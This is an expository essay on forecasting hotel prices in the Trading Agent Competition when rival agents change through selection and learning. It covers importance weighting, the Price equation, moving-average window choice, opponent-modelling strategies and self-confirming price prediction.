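# Forecasting in Tournaments Where the Other Agents Keep Changing

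## The problem and the competition in which it was stated

The Trading Agent Competition (TAC) is a tournament in which research groups enter computer programs, or agents, that trade against one another in simulated markets. Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan and Peter Wurman at North Carolina State led the group that started it in 2000. In the original game, the programs play travel agents, buying flights and hotel rooms for simulated clients. The tournament runs in rounds over several weeks. Low scorers drop out, and the remaining teams keep revising their code. A forecaster has to predict the next game's prices from a record of earlier games, even though the opponents may have changed since then.

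In the 2002 final, agents had good reason to buy flights at the start of a game, because flight prices tend to rise. But each flight fixes the day on which a client arrives or leaves, and whether those days are good depends on the cost of hotel rooms for the nights in between. Hotel prices carry no useful information until the fourth minute of a twelve-minute game, yet four of the eight finalists bought all their flights within 45 seconds on average. These agents needed a forecast of hotel prices. Their designers had data from 1,045 games in the seeding round alone, but 19 agents had played in that round and only eight remained, and designers had been changing their agents while the games were running.

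In *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition*, Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2004) compared the hotel price forecasts of the 2002 agents. Their own agent, Walverine, computed prices from economic theory without using past games, and it did as well as the best forecast learned from data. They wrote that one advantage of using theory is that past data can be misleading when the environment is not stationary, and that "a tournament setup like TAC naturally violates stationarity" because the set of agents changes through selection and through the learning and development of individual agents.

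They made this point in a few concluding sentences and did not test it. Their study ranked forecasting methods on 60 semifinal and final games. A test would have to keep the method the same and vary the age of the data or the mix of opponents. The closest they came was a pair of forecasts from two versions of one learning algorithm, trained on preliminary games from different years. The 2002 version did much worse. They considered whether the 2002 preliminary rounds had been less useful for predicting the finals, but thought a software bug was a more likely cause.

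Competitors knew that the other agents kept changing. Stone, Schapire and colleagues (2003), in *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions*, trained their price predictor on the assumption that past and future games are independent draws from one distribution. They said the assumption was false, since all the agents, including their own, were changing, but kept it because it made learning much easier. *SouthamptonTAC* (He and Jennings, 2003) gives an example of the errors that old data can cause. For the first hotel auction to close in each game of the 2002 final, their agent's forecast was off by $64 on average and by $174 at worst. The largest error came at the beginning of the final, when the agent's price history still consisted of seeding games, whose outcomes had been very different.

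### The travel game

Eight agents play each game and each serves eight clients, so 64 clients compete for the same rooms. Each client has preferred arrival and departure days within a five-day period, a premium of $50 to $150 it would pay for the better of two hotels, and a value of up to $200 for each of three kinds of entertainment. The tournament's server draws these preferences at random for every game. It then runs 28 auctions at once: eight for flights, eight for hotel nights and twelve for entertainment tickets, which the agents trade among themselves.

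Flights are in unlimited supply at a posted price, which starts between $250 and $400. About every half minute, the server changes the price by a random amount between a $10 fall and some maximum rise. The maximum rise starts at $10, so the price is at first as likely to fall as to rise. The maximum then grows steadily towards a final value between $10 and $90, which differs from flight to flight and which the agents cannot see. Agents cannot resell flights.

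Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues (2002), in *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition*, explain that the organisers introduced the upward drift in 2001 to give agents a real choice between committing early and waiting for information. In 2000 prices had no tendency to rise or fall, so waiting cost nothing on average, and most entrants bought near the end of the game.

Hotel rooms are scarce. Each of the two hotels, Tampa Towers and the plainer Shoreline Shanties, has 16 rooms on each of four nights, with a separate auction for each hotel and night. Bids go up, the 16 highest win, and every winner pays the 16th-highest bid. The eight auctions close in a random order that agents don't know in advance, one after four minutes and another each minute until the eleventh. Agents cannot withdraw their bids or resell rooms. A client must stay in the same hotel for the whole trip, so one missing night can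 make the flights and the other nights worthless.

For each client with a complete trip, the agent earns

utility = 1000 − 100 × (days off the preferred arrival + days off the preferred departure) + hotel bonus + entertainment bonus

and nothing for a client without one. The hotel bonus is the client's premium if it stays in the Towers. The agent's score for the game is the total utility of its eight clients minus what it spent, net of any income from selling tickets.

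A game that He and Jennings document shows how a client's best flight home can depend on hotel prices. The client wanted to arrive on day 1 and leave on day 4. Rooms in the Towers closed at $5, $238 and $155 for those three nights. The agent flew the client home on day 2, which incurred a penalty of 200 points but saved $393 in room charges. In another game the same three nights closed at $7, $92 and $70, so the second and third nights together would have cost $162, less than the penalty for skipping them. Leaving air fares and entertainment aside, the best day to fly home is day 2 in the first game and day 4 in the second. An agent that buys its flights in the first minute has to choose the return day before the auctions show whether rooms will be expensive.

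### The rounds

The format varied a little from year to year. In 2001 a qualifying round reduced the field from 28 agents to 16, and a seeding round then ranked those 16 for the semifinals. In 2002 there were 26 entrants, according to He and Jennings, and the opening round was mainly for practice and fine-tuning. *Trading Agents Competing* (Wellman, Cheng and colleagues, 2003) gives the number of games in each round.

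| Round, 2002 | Agents | Games | Who went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying | 26 entrants | 390 | 19 agents played in the next round |
| Seeding, 1–12 July | 19 | 1,045 | the top 16 |
| Semifinals, 28 July | 16, in two groups of 8 | 28 | the top 4 of each group |
| Final, 28 July | 8 | 32 | |

Almost all the data thus come from before the main cuts. Each agent played 440 seeding games, against opponents the organisers drew at random from the other 18. On average, fewer than three of a finalist's seven opponents in a seeding game also reached the final. A random draw of eight agents from 19 has about a one in 75,000 chance of producing exactly the eight finalists, so very likely none of the 1,045 seeding games had the same line-up as the 32 games of the final.

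The scoring of the seeding round also affected the data from its games. In 2002 a score from day n counted n times as much as one from the first day, and each agent's ten worst results did not count. If the games were spread evenly over the twelve days, the first four days made up about 13 percent of the weighted result and the last four about 54 percent. The organisers wanted teams to experiment early. A team could try an untested idea on the second of July with little risk to its result, but the effects would appear in the prices other teams recorded that day. A forecaster who averaged all the days equally gave those experiments as much influence as the versions the teams settled on later.

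In their account of the 2001 competition, the organisers, Wellman and colleagues, call the seeding round a serious test for agents during a period of intensive development and, as a side effect, a source of realistic data for designers who wanted statistics. But the more the teams learned from the tests, the less the data described the agents that came out of them. Stone, Littman and colleagues (2001) had already seen this in the first competition. In *ATTac-2000*, they describe developers changing their strategies in response to one another as a sort of "escalating arms race".

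Agents could change even more from one year to the next, so a returning team's name was weak evidence of its strategy. Twelve teams from 2001 entered again in 2002. According to *Trading Agents Competing*, the two top scorers of 2001 came back essentially unchanged, and two other agents had evolved from their earlier designs. Different designers had completely rewritten three agents, the original designers had substantially reworked two, and the other three had small or unknown changes.

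### Stationarity, selection and learning

The agent pool is all the agents in a tournament at a given time. A strategy profile lists the strategies played by all the agents in one game, and the travel game has eight agents. An environment is stationary if the probabilities of outcomes, given what an agent observes, stay the same over time. Let x be what an agent observes at the start of a game, such as flight prices and its clients' wishes, and let p be the hotel prices at the end. Stationarity then requires the conditional probability P(p | x) to be the same in every game, from the first week to the final.

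Prices can swing widely without violating this condition. Hotel prices in the travel game vary a great deal because client preferences and closing orders are random, and in the preliminary rounds the opponents vary too. If the organisers drew opponents from an unchanging pool, all of this variation would come from a fixed distribution, which agents could learn from a long enough record. The nonstationarity that matters in a tournament is a change in the distribution itself, caused by changes in the other agents.

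Such changes matter because prices depend on how the agents bid, as well as on the supply of rooms and the distribution of clients' wishes, which the rules fix. He and Jennings ran games under the usual rules with different mixtures of agents. Hotel rooms closed at $240 on average in the mixtures weighted towards agents that buy every flight at the start and never change their plans, and at $67 in those made up mostly of cautious agents that adjust their plans.

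Selection changes the agent pool by eliminating, retaining or copying agents according to their results. Individual learning changes one agent's strategy, whether through its own algorithm during play or through its developers' work between games. The two can occur together and change the pool in the same direction. In *Trading Agents Competing*, Wellman and colleagues assumed that the 2002 agents grew more competent from round to round as their programmers worked on them, and noted that promoting the best performers would amplify the effect.

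A forecaster that knows who is playing can adjust for selection by setting aside the games of eliminated agents, or by estimating how prices differ when a particular opponent is present. TAC concealed opponents' identities during preliminary games but revealed them afterwards. From the semifinals on, the same eight agents met repeatedly, so everyone knew the line-up. ATTac, the agent of Stone and his co-workers, was the only one in 2002 to use this information in its forecasts. Knowing the names helps much less with individual learning, because an agent keeps its name when its developers replace its strategy.

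### Forecasts from data and forecasts from a model

A data-based forecast is an estimate from the outcomes of earlier games. The simplest kind is an average, for which the designer has to choose how many past games to include. In 2002 the agent harami used the mean price over the preceding 200 games as its prediction, while cuhk used only the last ten. Averaging over more games reduces the effect of luck in individual games but makes the forecast slower to reflect changes in the pool of agents. More elaborate data-based methods, including ATTac's, learn how hotel prices depend on game-specific information, meaning facts about the current game such as its opening flight prices.

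In Wellman and colleagues' price study, a model-based forecast is one derived from the rules of the game and an assumption about how agents behave, with little or no past data. Walverine looked for a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which demand equals supply when every agent takes prices as given. It added the demand of its own eight clients to the expected demand of the other 56, which it could calculate from the published distribution of preferences, and adjusted prices until demand for each hotel night came to about 16 rooms. Outdated games could not distort this calculation, but it relied on an assumption about the other agents, which can become more or less accurate when the pool changes, without the forecaster knowing. Wellman and his co-authors expected that the best methods would eventually combine the two kinds of reasoning.

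"Model-based" has another meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. There, a model-based algorithm plans using a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, while a model-free algorithm learns what to do without one. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), which classifies algorithms by how they cope with non-stationarity, covers both types. A model-based algorithm may learn its model entirely from experience, in which case the model goes out of date along with that experience. Stone and colleagues describe ATTac as learning a model of price dynamics from past auctions. Its forecast is still data-based in the sense that matters in a changing tournament, because its numbers come from games that other agents played.

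## Theory: how selection and learning change what past data mean

The outcome of a game depends on who plays, and a forecaster in the early rounds does not know who will. Let y be the outcome to forecast, such as the closing price of a hotel room, let x be what the forecaster observes at the start, and let s be a strategy profile. If q_t(s) is the probability that profile s plays game t, the distribution of outcomes in that game is

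P_t(y | x) = Σ_s q_t(s) P(y | x, s)

The sum runs over all the profiles that could play. The term P(y | x, s) is the distribution of outcomes when the profile is s. The rules of the game and the programs in s determine it, so it stays the same over time, as long as "strategy" covers everything that governs an agent's behaviour, including what it has learned from earlier games. An agent that has learned something since last week therefore counts as playing a new strategy. With the rules fixed, any change in P_t(y | x) then comes from the weights q_t(s). (In the travel game the server sets flight prices without regard to who is playing, so the weights do not depend on them.)

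A historical average weights each profile by how often it occurred in the past. If m(s) is the mean outcome under profile s, an average over many old games approaches Σ_s q_past(s) m(s), while the mean for the next game is Σ_s q_now(s) m(s). More data from the same period cannot remove the difference between these means.

The mean room prices that He and Jennings recorded illustrate how large the error could be. Rooms averaged $240 in games dominated by early flight buyers and $67 among cautious agents. Suppose these are the means under two profiles, and that the early buyers played 950 of 1,000 past games and the cautious agents played the other 50. The historical average is then about $231. If the cautious profile now has a 90 percent chance of playing, the expected price is 0.1 × 240 + 0.9 × 67, or about $84. The historical average is $147 too high, and adding another 10,000 games played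 in the old proportions would not correct it.

### Conditions, weights and new profiles

Old games can mislead because the observed conditions x have changed, known profiles have become more or less common, or new profiles have appeared.

A change in the conditions alone, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift, does the least harm. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A smoking ban changes how many people have each habit but not the risk for a person with given habits, so a correct model of that risk needs no adjustment. In the travel game, a forecaster who has learned how hotel prices depend on flight prices can use that relation in a game with unusual flights. A plain average of past hotel prices ignores the flights and will be wrong in such a game even if the agent pool never changes. Storkey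 adds that the argument requires an adequate model. A straight line fitted to a curved relation may fit well where most of the old data lie and badly where the new cases fall. Giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones then improves the fit.

A change in the weights on known profiles is harder to notice because the profile is often hidden. Storkey describes a similar case, "source component shift", in which the data come from several components whose strengths change. Each component behaves as before, but the overall relation between x and y changes. If the forecaster can see who is playing and uses this information, as ATTac did, the profile becomes part of x and the problem reduces to a change in observed conditions.

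A new profile adds a term to the sum about which the old games contain no direct evidence.

### Reweighting old games

Importance weighting corrects for changed weights by counting each old game in proportion to q_now(s)/q_past(s). In the example, each game with early buyers gets a weight of 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, and each game with cautious agents gets 0.9/0.05, or 18. The weighted average is $84, the correct value. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove the general result that the expected weighted error on old data equals the expected error on new data if every case that can occur now could also occur in the old data. The same method corrects for a change in x, using the probabilities of the observed conditions instead of those of the profiles.

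The correction makes the forecast noisier. In the example, 50 of the 1,000 games now carry 90 percent of the total weight. If outcomes vary equally under both profiles, the weighted average is as precise as a plain average over (Σw)²/Σw² games, where w is each game's weight. Here that is about 62 games. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) describes the extreme case, in which a few very large weights make the predictor depend on a handful of old cases or even a single one.

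One compromise, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives the plain average, and 1 gives the full correction. With a power of one half, the example's forecast is as precise as one based on 271 games, but at $169 it is still twice the true mean. In *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023) instead weight both the old and the new cases, and report a large gain in effective sample size over ordinary reweighting.

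Payoffs follow the same formula as prices. In *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2020) trained an agent separately against each of several opponents to estimate the value of every action against each one. They proved that in a game with a single decision, an action's value against an opponent drawn at random is the average of these values, weighted by each opponent's probability. In longer games the rule is an approximation, because the agent learns during play which opponent it is facing.

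Smith and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated soccer game with five opponents. One agent trained against an equal mix of the five, while another divided the same 300,000 steps of practice among them and then combined the results. Across 860 mixes, the combined agent did somewhat better, although its results varied slightly more. In a second game, about harvesting apples, they added a classifier that guessed the opponent's identity during play. Performance improved, but its variance was much larger, which they attributed to wrong guesses. All the opponents were frozen copies that the agent had already practised against. The results support reweighting when the mix of known opponents changes, but they don't show how the agent would do against an unfamiliar one.

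### Opponents with no record

If a profile never played, q_past(s) is zero and the weight q_now(s)/q_past(s) is undefined. Fang and colleagues prove that reweighting then always understates the expected error, because it omits the error from new cases. A forecaster who tests a method on reweighted old games will therefore overestimate its accuracy.

They illustrate the problem with red and blue points spread over a grid of four squares. The training data came only from the two squares on the left, while the test covered all four. With one arrangement of the colours, reweighting the training data still produced a good classifier, but with another it failed completely. A classifier trained on old cases may happen to work on new ones, but no reweighting of the old cases can show whether it does. Their solution is to add a few examples from the new squares to the training data. In a tournament,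 the equivalent is to play some games against the new opponents.

When selection eliminates some agents and the others don't change, every remaining strategy has a record. But when an agent learns, it changes its strategy, and the new one has no record unless the agent has used it before.

The exact combination of survivors may still be new, as it very probably was in the 2002 final. To use the seeding games for the final, a forecaster has to assume something about how agents' effects combine, for example that each agent raises or lowers prices by a fixed amount whoever else is playing. The forecaster can then estimate each finalist's effect from its 440 seeding games. This is a small step towards a model-based forecast, and it fails if an agent's effect depends on which other agents are playing.

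### Separating selection from learning

Evolutionary biologists have a formula that divides the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. George Price published it in the early 1970s. Let z be a measurable trait of an agent, such as its usual bid, and let w be the number of places it fills in the next round: 0 if it is eliminated, 1 if it survives, 2 if the organisers enter a second copy. Let Δz be the change in the trait between rounds. The change in the mean trait is

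Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where w̄ is the mean of w, Cov is the covariance and E the average over the original agents. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. If f_i is agent i's share of the pool before the cut, its share afterwards is f_i′ = f_i w_i/w̄. The mean trait goes from Σ f_i z_i to Σ f_i′(z_i + Δz_i), and the difference between the two is

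Σ (f_i′ − f_i) z_i + Σ f_i′ Δz_i

The left-hand sum is the effect of the changed shares and equals the covariance term. The right-hand sum is the average change within the surviving agents.

Suppose eight agents bid 60, 70, 80 and so on up to 130, with a mean of 95. The four lowest bidders survive, and their mean is 75. Each of them then raises its bid by 10, which brings the mean to 85. Half the agents survive, so w̄ = 0.5. The covariance of w and z is −10, and dividing it by w̄ gives a selection term of −20. The average of wΔz is 5, and dividing it by w̄ gives a learning term of +10. The two terms add up to the net change in the mean, −10, which on its own doesn't show how much selection and learning each contributed.

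Other features of the pool have changed more than the mean. The standard deviation of the bids has fallen from about 23 to 11. If the organisers enter each survivor twice, so that eight agents play again, the second-highest bid falls from 120 to 100. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the price falls by twice as much as the average bid.

The example also shows that a partial correction may not help. The mean bid over all the old games is 95, and discarding the eliminated agents' records brings it to 75. The true figure is 85, so both estimates are wrong by 10. If the survivors had raised their bids by 15 instead of 10, the plain average would be wrong by 5 and the corrected one by 15, because the correction removes only the effect of selection, which learning had partly offset. Discarding the eliminated agents does help when selection and learning push in the same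 direction. If the survivors had lowered their bids by 10, the plain average would be wrong by 30 and the corrected one by only 10.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity and cannot be used by itself to predict anything. It applies to two pools already observed. Its covariance term also counts luck as selection. An agent may survive a cut because it drew easy clients, and the term includes that effect along with the effect of its strategy. Gardner explains that using each agent's expected success instead of its actual success isolates the repeatable part. A tournament forecaster would have to estimate expected success from noisy scores.

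To apply the formula, an analyst must also decide which new agent descends from which old one. If different designers rewrite an agent but keep its name, the analyst can count this as a large change in one agent or as one agent leaving and another arriving. Frank extends the formula to cover arrivals, adapting work by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith. If newcomers make up a fraction p of the new pool, the change in the mean is 1 − p times the result of the formula above, plus p times the newcomers' mean minus the old mean. Suppose that one newcomer bidding 135 joins the four survivors. The change is then 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (135 − 95) = 0. The mean bid stays at 95, although half the original agents have gone and every survivor has changed its bid.

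Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, did such an accounting with real records. They followed the topics of 23,162 novels by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940, and separated the changes due to authors arriving, authors leaving and authors changing their subjects. Turnover mattered more than individual change, and arrivals had almost twice the effect of departures. We can't infer the proportions in a programming contest from this result, but a tournament record covering every version of every agent would allow the same calculation.

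### How many past games to average

A forecaster who cannot identify the strategies can still give recent games more weight than old ones. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* distinguishes opponents that change smoothly from those that change abruptly, and the best number of games to average differs greatly between the two.

Take smooth change first. Suppose that the expected price moves by d in the same direction with every game, and that luck adds independent noise with variance v to each outcome. The forecast for the next game is the average of the last n. The newest of these games is one step old and the oldest n steps, so their average age is (n + 1)/2 and the forecast lags behind by d(n + 1)/2. Averaging reduces the variance of the noise to v/n. The expected squared error, measured against the next game's expected price, is therefore

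error = v/n + d²(n + 1)²/4

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives n²(n + 1) = 2v/d². If the noise has a standard deviation of $40 (v = 1,600) and the drift is $1 a game (d = 1), the best whole number for n is 14.

| Games averaged | Squared error from noise | Squared error from drift | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1 | $40 |
| 10 | 160 | 30 | $14 |
| 14 | 114 | 56 | $13 |
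| 50 | 32 | 650 | $26 |
| 200 | 8 | 10,100 | $101 |

These numbers are illustrative and are not evidence of whether the agents that averaged 10 or 200 past games in 2002 chose well. With the same noise and no drift, the error would be about $13 when averaging 10 games and $3 when averaging 200. The longer average is better whenever the drift is below about 12 cents a game.

*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) derives the same scaling for changes of limited size in any direction. The best window length is proportional to d^(−2/3) and the error to d^(1/3), where d is the rate of change. If the agents change eight times more slowly, the best window becomes four times longer, but the error only halves.

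If the drift is steady, a straight line fitted to past prices predicts better than a plain average. In the example, a line fitted to the last 200 prices and extended by one game would have an error of about $6, less than half that of the best average. But the line assumes the trend will continue. Designers who find that their agents bid too much may lower the bids for a week and then stop, or lower them too far and raise them again.

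### When a round ends

The pool and the weights on profiles both change abruptly at the end of a round. The organisers cut several agents at once, and in 2002 the survivors' designers then had sixteen days to revise their programs before the semifinals. During the seeding round, the draw spread the weights over tens of thousands of profiles, but from the semifinals on, a single group of eight played every game of its series. No agents were cut during a series, so only learning could change the pool until the series ended.

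In the first game after a cut, no window of past games helps, because every past game was played before the cut. Suppose the expected price has fallen by $50 and the noise is unchanged. Any average of old games is off by at least about $50. After one new game, that result alone is a better forecast, with an error of $40. After four new games, their average has an error of $20, while a moving average over 200 games is off by about $49 because 196 of its games are old.

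After a small jump, however, such as a $10 fall in price, the 200-game average remains the better forecast until 18 new games are available, which is more than half of the 32 games in the 2002 final. Discarding all the old data at the start of a round is therefore a mistake when the cut has made little difference.

Han and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses the window without knowing in advance how fast or how suddenly the environment changes. It compares the average over each window with the averages over all shorter ones, and treats a difference as a sign of change if it is larger than noise would explain. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of estimated change and noise. They prove that the resulting error is within a logarithmic factor of the bound for the best window. If the environment changed suddenly K periods ago, the algorithm does about as well as a forecaster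 who knew the date and used only the data since then. It needs games played after the change to detect it, so it cannot improve the first forecast after a cut.

*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) tested training windows of 100 to 2,000 observations in a program that looks for anomalies in a stream of data. After a sudden change in the stream, the program adapted more slowly with the longest window than with the shortest, but eventually performed better. A long window becomes an advantage once new data have filled it, and a final of 32 games is far too short to fill a window of 200.

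### When the pool changes and the forecast does not

Wellman and colleagues' claim that a tournament "naturally violates stationarity" can safely be applied to the agents, but it extends to prices only if changes in the pool of agents affect those prices. In the mixture formula, the error of a historical average is Σ_s (q_now(s) − q_past(s)) m(s). This is zero if all profiles have the same mean outcome, or if the effects of shifts in weight toward high-mean and low-mean profiles cancel. In Han and colleagues' analysis, too, old data cause bias only to the extent that the mean of the quantity being forecast has moved. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) applies the same principle to learning in general, measuring drift only by its effect on the quantities being learned.

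In the travel game, agents can change without affecting the price. If an agent raises its bid for a room from $300 to $500 but the 16th-highest bid, which sets the price, stays at $120, the price does not change. Eliminating an agent whose bids were always too low to win would not affect the price either, unless its replacement bid more.

A forecast of the mean can also stay correct while other forecasts from the same data become wrong. In the example with the newcomer, the mean bid stayed at 95 while the highest rose from 130 to 135 and the lowest from 60 to 70. An agent may need the probability of a very high price, perhaps because one missing night would ruin a client's trip. It can misjudge that probability if it relies on old games, even when their average is still accurate.

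Old data remained useful in the 2002 competition. Wellman and colleagues took the predictor that ATTac had learned from the 2001 preliminary games, switched off its information about opponents' identities, and applied it to the 2002 semifinals and final. Although the agent pool had changed, the predictor was one of the two most accurate on the measure that scores a forecast by the trips an agent would choose using it. It used the flight prices in each game, and the relation between flight and hotel prices had apparently changed less than the agents had.

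## Theory: forecasting opponents who are also learning

In the calculations so far, the opponents changed in the same way whatever the forecaster did. If they learn from each game, the forecast itself can cause them to change. The forecaster acts on its forecast, its opponents see the action and adjust their play, and the forecast turns out wrong.

### Five responses to a changing opponent

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* sorts algorithms into five groups by how they deal with a changing opponent: ignore, forget, respond to target opponents, learn opponent models, and theory of mind. The differences between these groups are easier to calculate in repeated rock-paper-scissors than in the prisoner's dilemma, which the survey uses as its example. A win scores 1 point, a loss scores −1, and a tie scores 0. If the opponent starts by playing rock half the time and each of the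 other moves a quarter of the time, paper at first averages 0.25 points a game, rock averages 0, and scissors averages −0.25.

An algorithm that ignores change treats all past moves as samples from one fixed mix. Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, counts how often the opponent has made each move and plays the best reply to those frequencies. Against this opponent it soon settles on paper. If, after 100 games, the opponent switches to playing scissors half the time, paper loses 0.25 points a game, but fictitious play keeps choosing it for about 50 more games. If the switch comes after 1,000 games, it keeps choosing paper for about 500 more.

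Forgetting old games shortens the delay. An agent that counts only the last 20 games abandons paper about seven games after the switch. But even if the opponent never changes, luck makes the wrong move look best in nearly a quarter of 20-game samples. The method also fails when the opponent switches every few games, because recent play then predicts the next move poorly. Some algorithms in this group have guarantees that hold only for particular opponents. WoLF-PHC, which adjusts its own learning speed, was designed to settle on a stationary strategy when the opponent also uses WoLF-PHC, and has no such guarantee against other opponents.

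Responding to a target opponent means preparing for one kind of opponent in advance. Minimax-Q assumes an opponent that tries to minimise the learner's reward. In rock-paper-scissors, this leads the learner to play each move a third of the time. No opponent can beat that strategy on average, but it also earns nothing on average, even against an opponent that always plays rock. Other algorithms work from a list of strategies the opponent might use. If the learner knows that the opponent alternates between the rock-heavy and the scissors-heavy mix, it only has to work out from recent moves which one is in use, then play paper against the first or rock against the second. The method fails if the opponent adopts a strategy that is not on the list. For example, if the opponent starts playing whatever would have beaten the learner's last move, a learner that keeps repeating paper or rock loses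 every game.

An algorithm that learns models could discover this new strategy by recording what the opponent does after each of the learner's own moves. It could then win every game by playing rock, scissors and paper in rotation. Such algorithms usually assume that the opponent keeps each strategy for a while, and they fail if it changes faster than they can learn. They can also learn the wrong model. While the learner follows its winning rotation, the opponent repeats paper, rock, scissors, as a program with a fixed rotation would. The two programs behave differently only when the learner breaks the pattern. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites research on human players in which many models also fit the same behaviour.

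Theory of mind is for opponents that also model the learner. Suppose the opponent expects rock and so plays paper. A learner that anticipates this plays scissors, and an opponent that anticipates scissors plays rock. The learner wins by reasoning one step further than its opponent, but reasoning two steps further loses, as when it plays scissors against an opponent that just plays rock. The learner therefore has to know where the opponent's reasoning starts and how far it goes. According to the survey, designers must also specify the starting strategies in advance, and computing the best replies can take a lot of computation.

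In these terms, the ten-game average that cuhk used in 2002 is a form of forgetting. Walverine is closer to the algorithms that target a particular kind of opponent, since it assumed its opponents take prices as given.

### The argument for starting from the rules

Economists have a well-known argument for forecasting in Walverine's way. Robert Lucas made it in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, against the practice of predicting the effects of a new government policy from relations estimated under old ones. People had made their decisions with the old policy in view, he argued, and would decide differently under a new one. In a tournament, the change comes from the other agents instead of a government, and the argument goes like this:

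1. Prices result from the agents' decisions, together with the rules and chance.
2. An agent's decisions depend on what the agent or its designers expect the others to do.
3. When the other agents change, those expectations change, and the decisions change with them.
4. A relation estimated from old games therefore reflects decisions that suited the old opponents, and it may break down.
5. The rules of the game and the agents' aims stay the same.
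6. From the rules, the aims and an assumption about how agents pursue those aims, a forecaster can compute the decisions that suit the new situation.

If all six premises hold, a model-based forecast can stay accurate through a change that ruins a data-based one.

A change in the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors shows how this could work. Suppose the players have been making each move a third of the time, and the organisers then double the stakes whenever rock beats scissors. In the new Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, the players choose rock only a quarter of the time, even though rock can now win more. They choose paper half the time and scissors a quarter. (Against this mix, all three moves earn zero on average, so neither player can gain by changing.) These figures can be calculated from the payoffs without any records of play, and could not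 have been found from records of the old game.

Premise 5 is fairly safe in TAC because the organisers publish the rules, the scoring formula and the distribution of client preferences. Under premise 4, a relation may break down but need not, and the link between flight and hotel prices apparently changed little between 2001 and 2002.

Premise 6 is the weakest. If the players in the example are attracted by the bigger prize and start playing rock half the time, the equilibrium forecast is further from the truth than the old forecast of a third for each move. People do not reliably play the equilibrium even in the ordinary game. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had people play repeatedly against randomly assigned partners. The equilibrium predicts random choices, but the group's choices kept moving in cycles. A model of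 how individuals respond to earlier results explained the cycles with no adjustable parameters.

The objection is to a particular behavioural assumption, which a forecaster can replace with a better one. But evidence for a better one has to come from watching the players, and it can go out of date. Playing more games also doesn't reduce an error in the assumption unless the forecaster checks the model against those games.

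### Self-confirming predictions

One can assume that all the agents forecast prices and bid using the same forecast. The forecast then helps determine the prices, so a forecaster can look for one that comes true when every agent uses it. *Self-Confirming Price Prediction for Bidding in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions* (Osepayshvili, Wellman and colleagues, 2005) developed this idea for a problem that resembles buying hotel nights. Five agents compete for five time slots, each sold in its own auction. Each agent has a job that needs between one and five slots, and if it wins too few, it has paid for slots it cannot use.

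They call a prediction self-confirming if it equals the distribution of final prices that results when all the agents bid on the basis of it. To find one, they proceed as follows:

1. Guess the prices. They started with zero for every slot.
2. Draw the agents' preferences at random and simulate a game in which every agent bids as if the guess were correct. Repeat this for a million games.
3. Collect the final prices. Their distribution becomes the new guess.
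4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the new distribution is nearly the same as the old one.

"Nearly the same" means that, for every slot, the probability of a price at or below any given level differs by at most one percentage point between the two distributions. The procedure met this standard in six rounds, and the resulting mean prices fell from 10.8 for the first slot to 1.0 for the last. In 21 variants with different numbers of agents and slots, it took at most 11 rounds.

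A simpler case shows why the procedure can converge and how it can fail. Agents that expect a high price tend to bid less. Suppose that when they all expect a price p, the actual price is 100 − p/2. After an initial forecast of zero, the next forecasts are 100, 50, 75 and 62.5, and they converge to about 66.7, where the forecast equals the actual price. If the agents react more strongly, so that the actual price is 120 − p, the forecasts alternate forever between 120 and 0. Their average, 60, is the correct forecast. Osepayshvili and colleagues included a similar safeguard, which returns the average of the last few forecasts if the procedure has not settled after a set number of rounds.

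The safeguard does not help when there is no self-confirming prediction to find. An example with two goods and two agents proves that this can happen. Agent 1 values the pair at 30 and a single good at nothing. Agent 2 values either good at 20 but wants only one. If agent 1 buys both, the prices total at most 30, so at least one good is priced at 15 or less and agent 2 wants it too. If agent 2 buys one good instead, nobody buys the other, so its price must be zero. Agent 2 would then pay nothing for its own good, since it could take the other for free, and with both prices at zero agent 1 wants the pair. No fixed prices are consistent with what both agents want, so no forecast can be correct when agents act on it in this way. The procedure oscillated for 100 rounds and returned an average. Agents that bid using that average generally lost money, while staying out would have lost them nothing.

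In this example the preferences are fixed and known. The paper conjectures that approximately self-confirming predictions exist in most cases where preferences vary enough from game to game.

Wellman, Sodomka and Greenwald (2012), in *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions*, connected these predictions with equilibrium. They studied auctions in which all agents submit sealed bids at the same time, assuming that agents draw their values independently and that an agent's result in each auction depends only on its own bid and the highest bid among the others. Under these conditions, a set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every agent bids optimally given a correct forecast of the others' highest bids, or randomizes among such optimal strategies. If all agents also draw their values from the same distribution, the forecast is self-confirming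 in any equilibrium where they all use the same non-random strategy.

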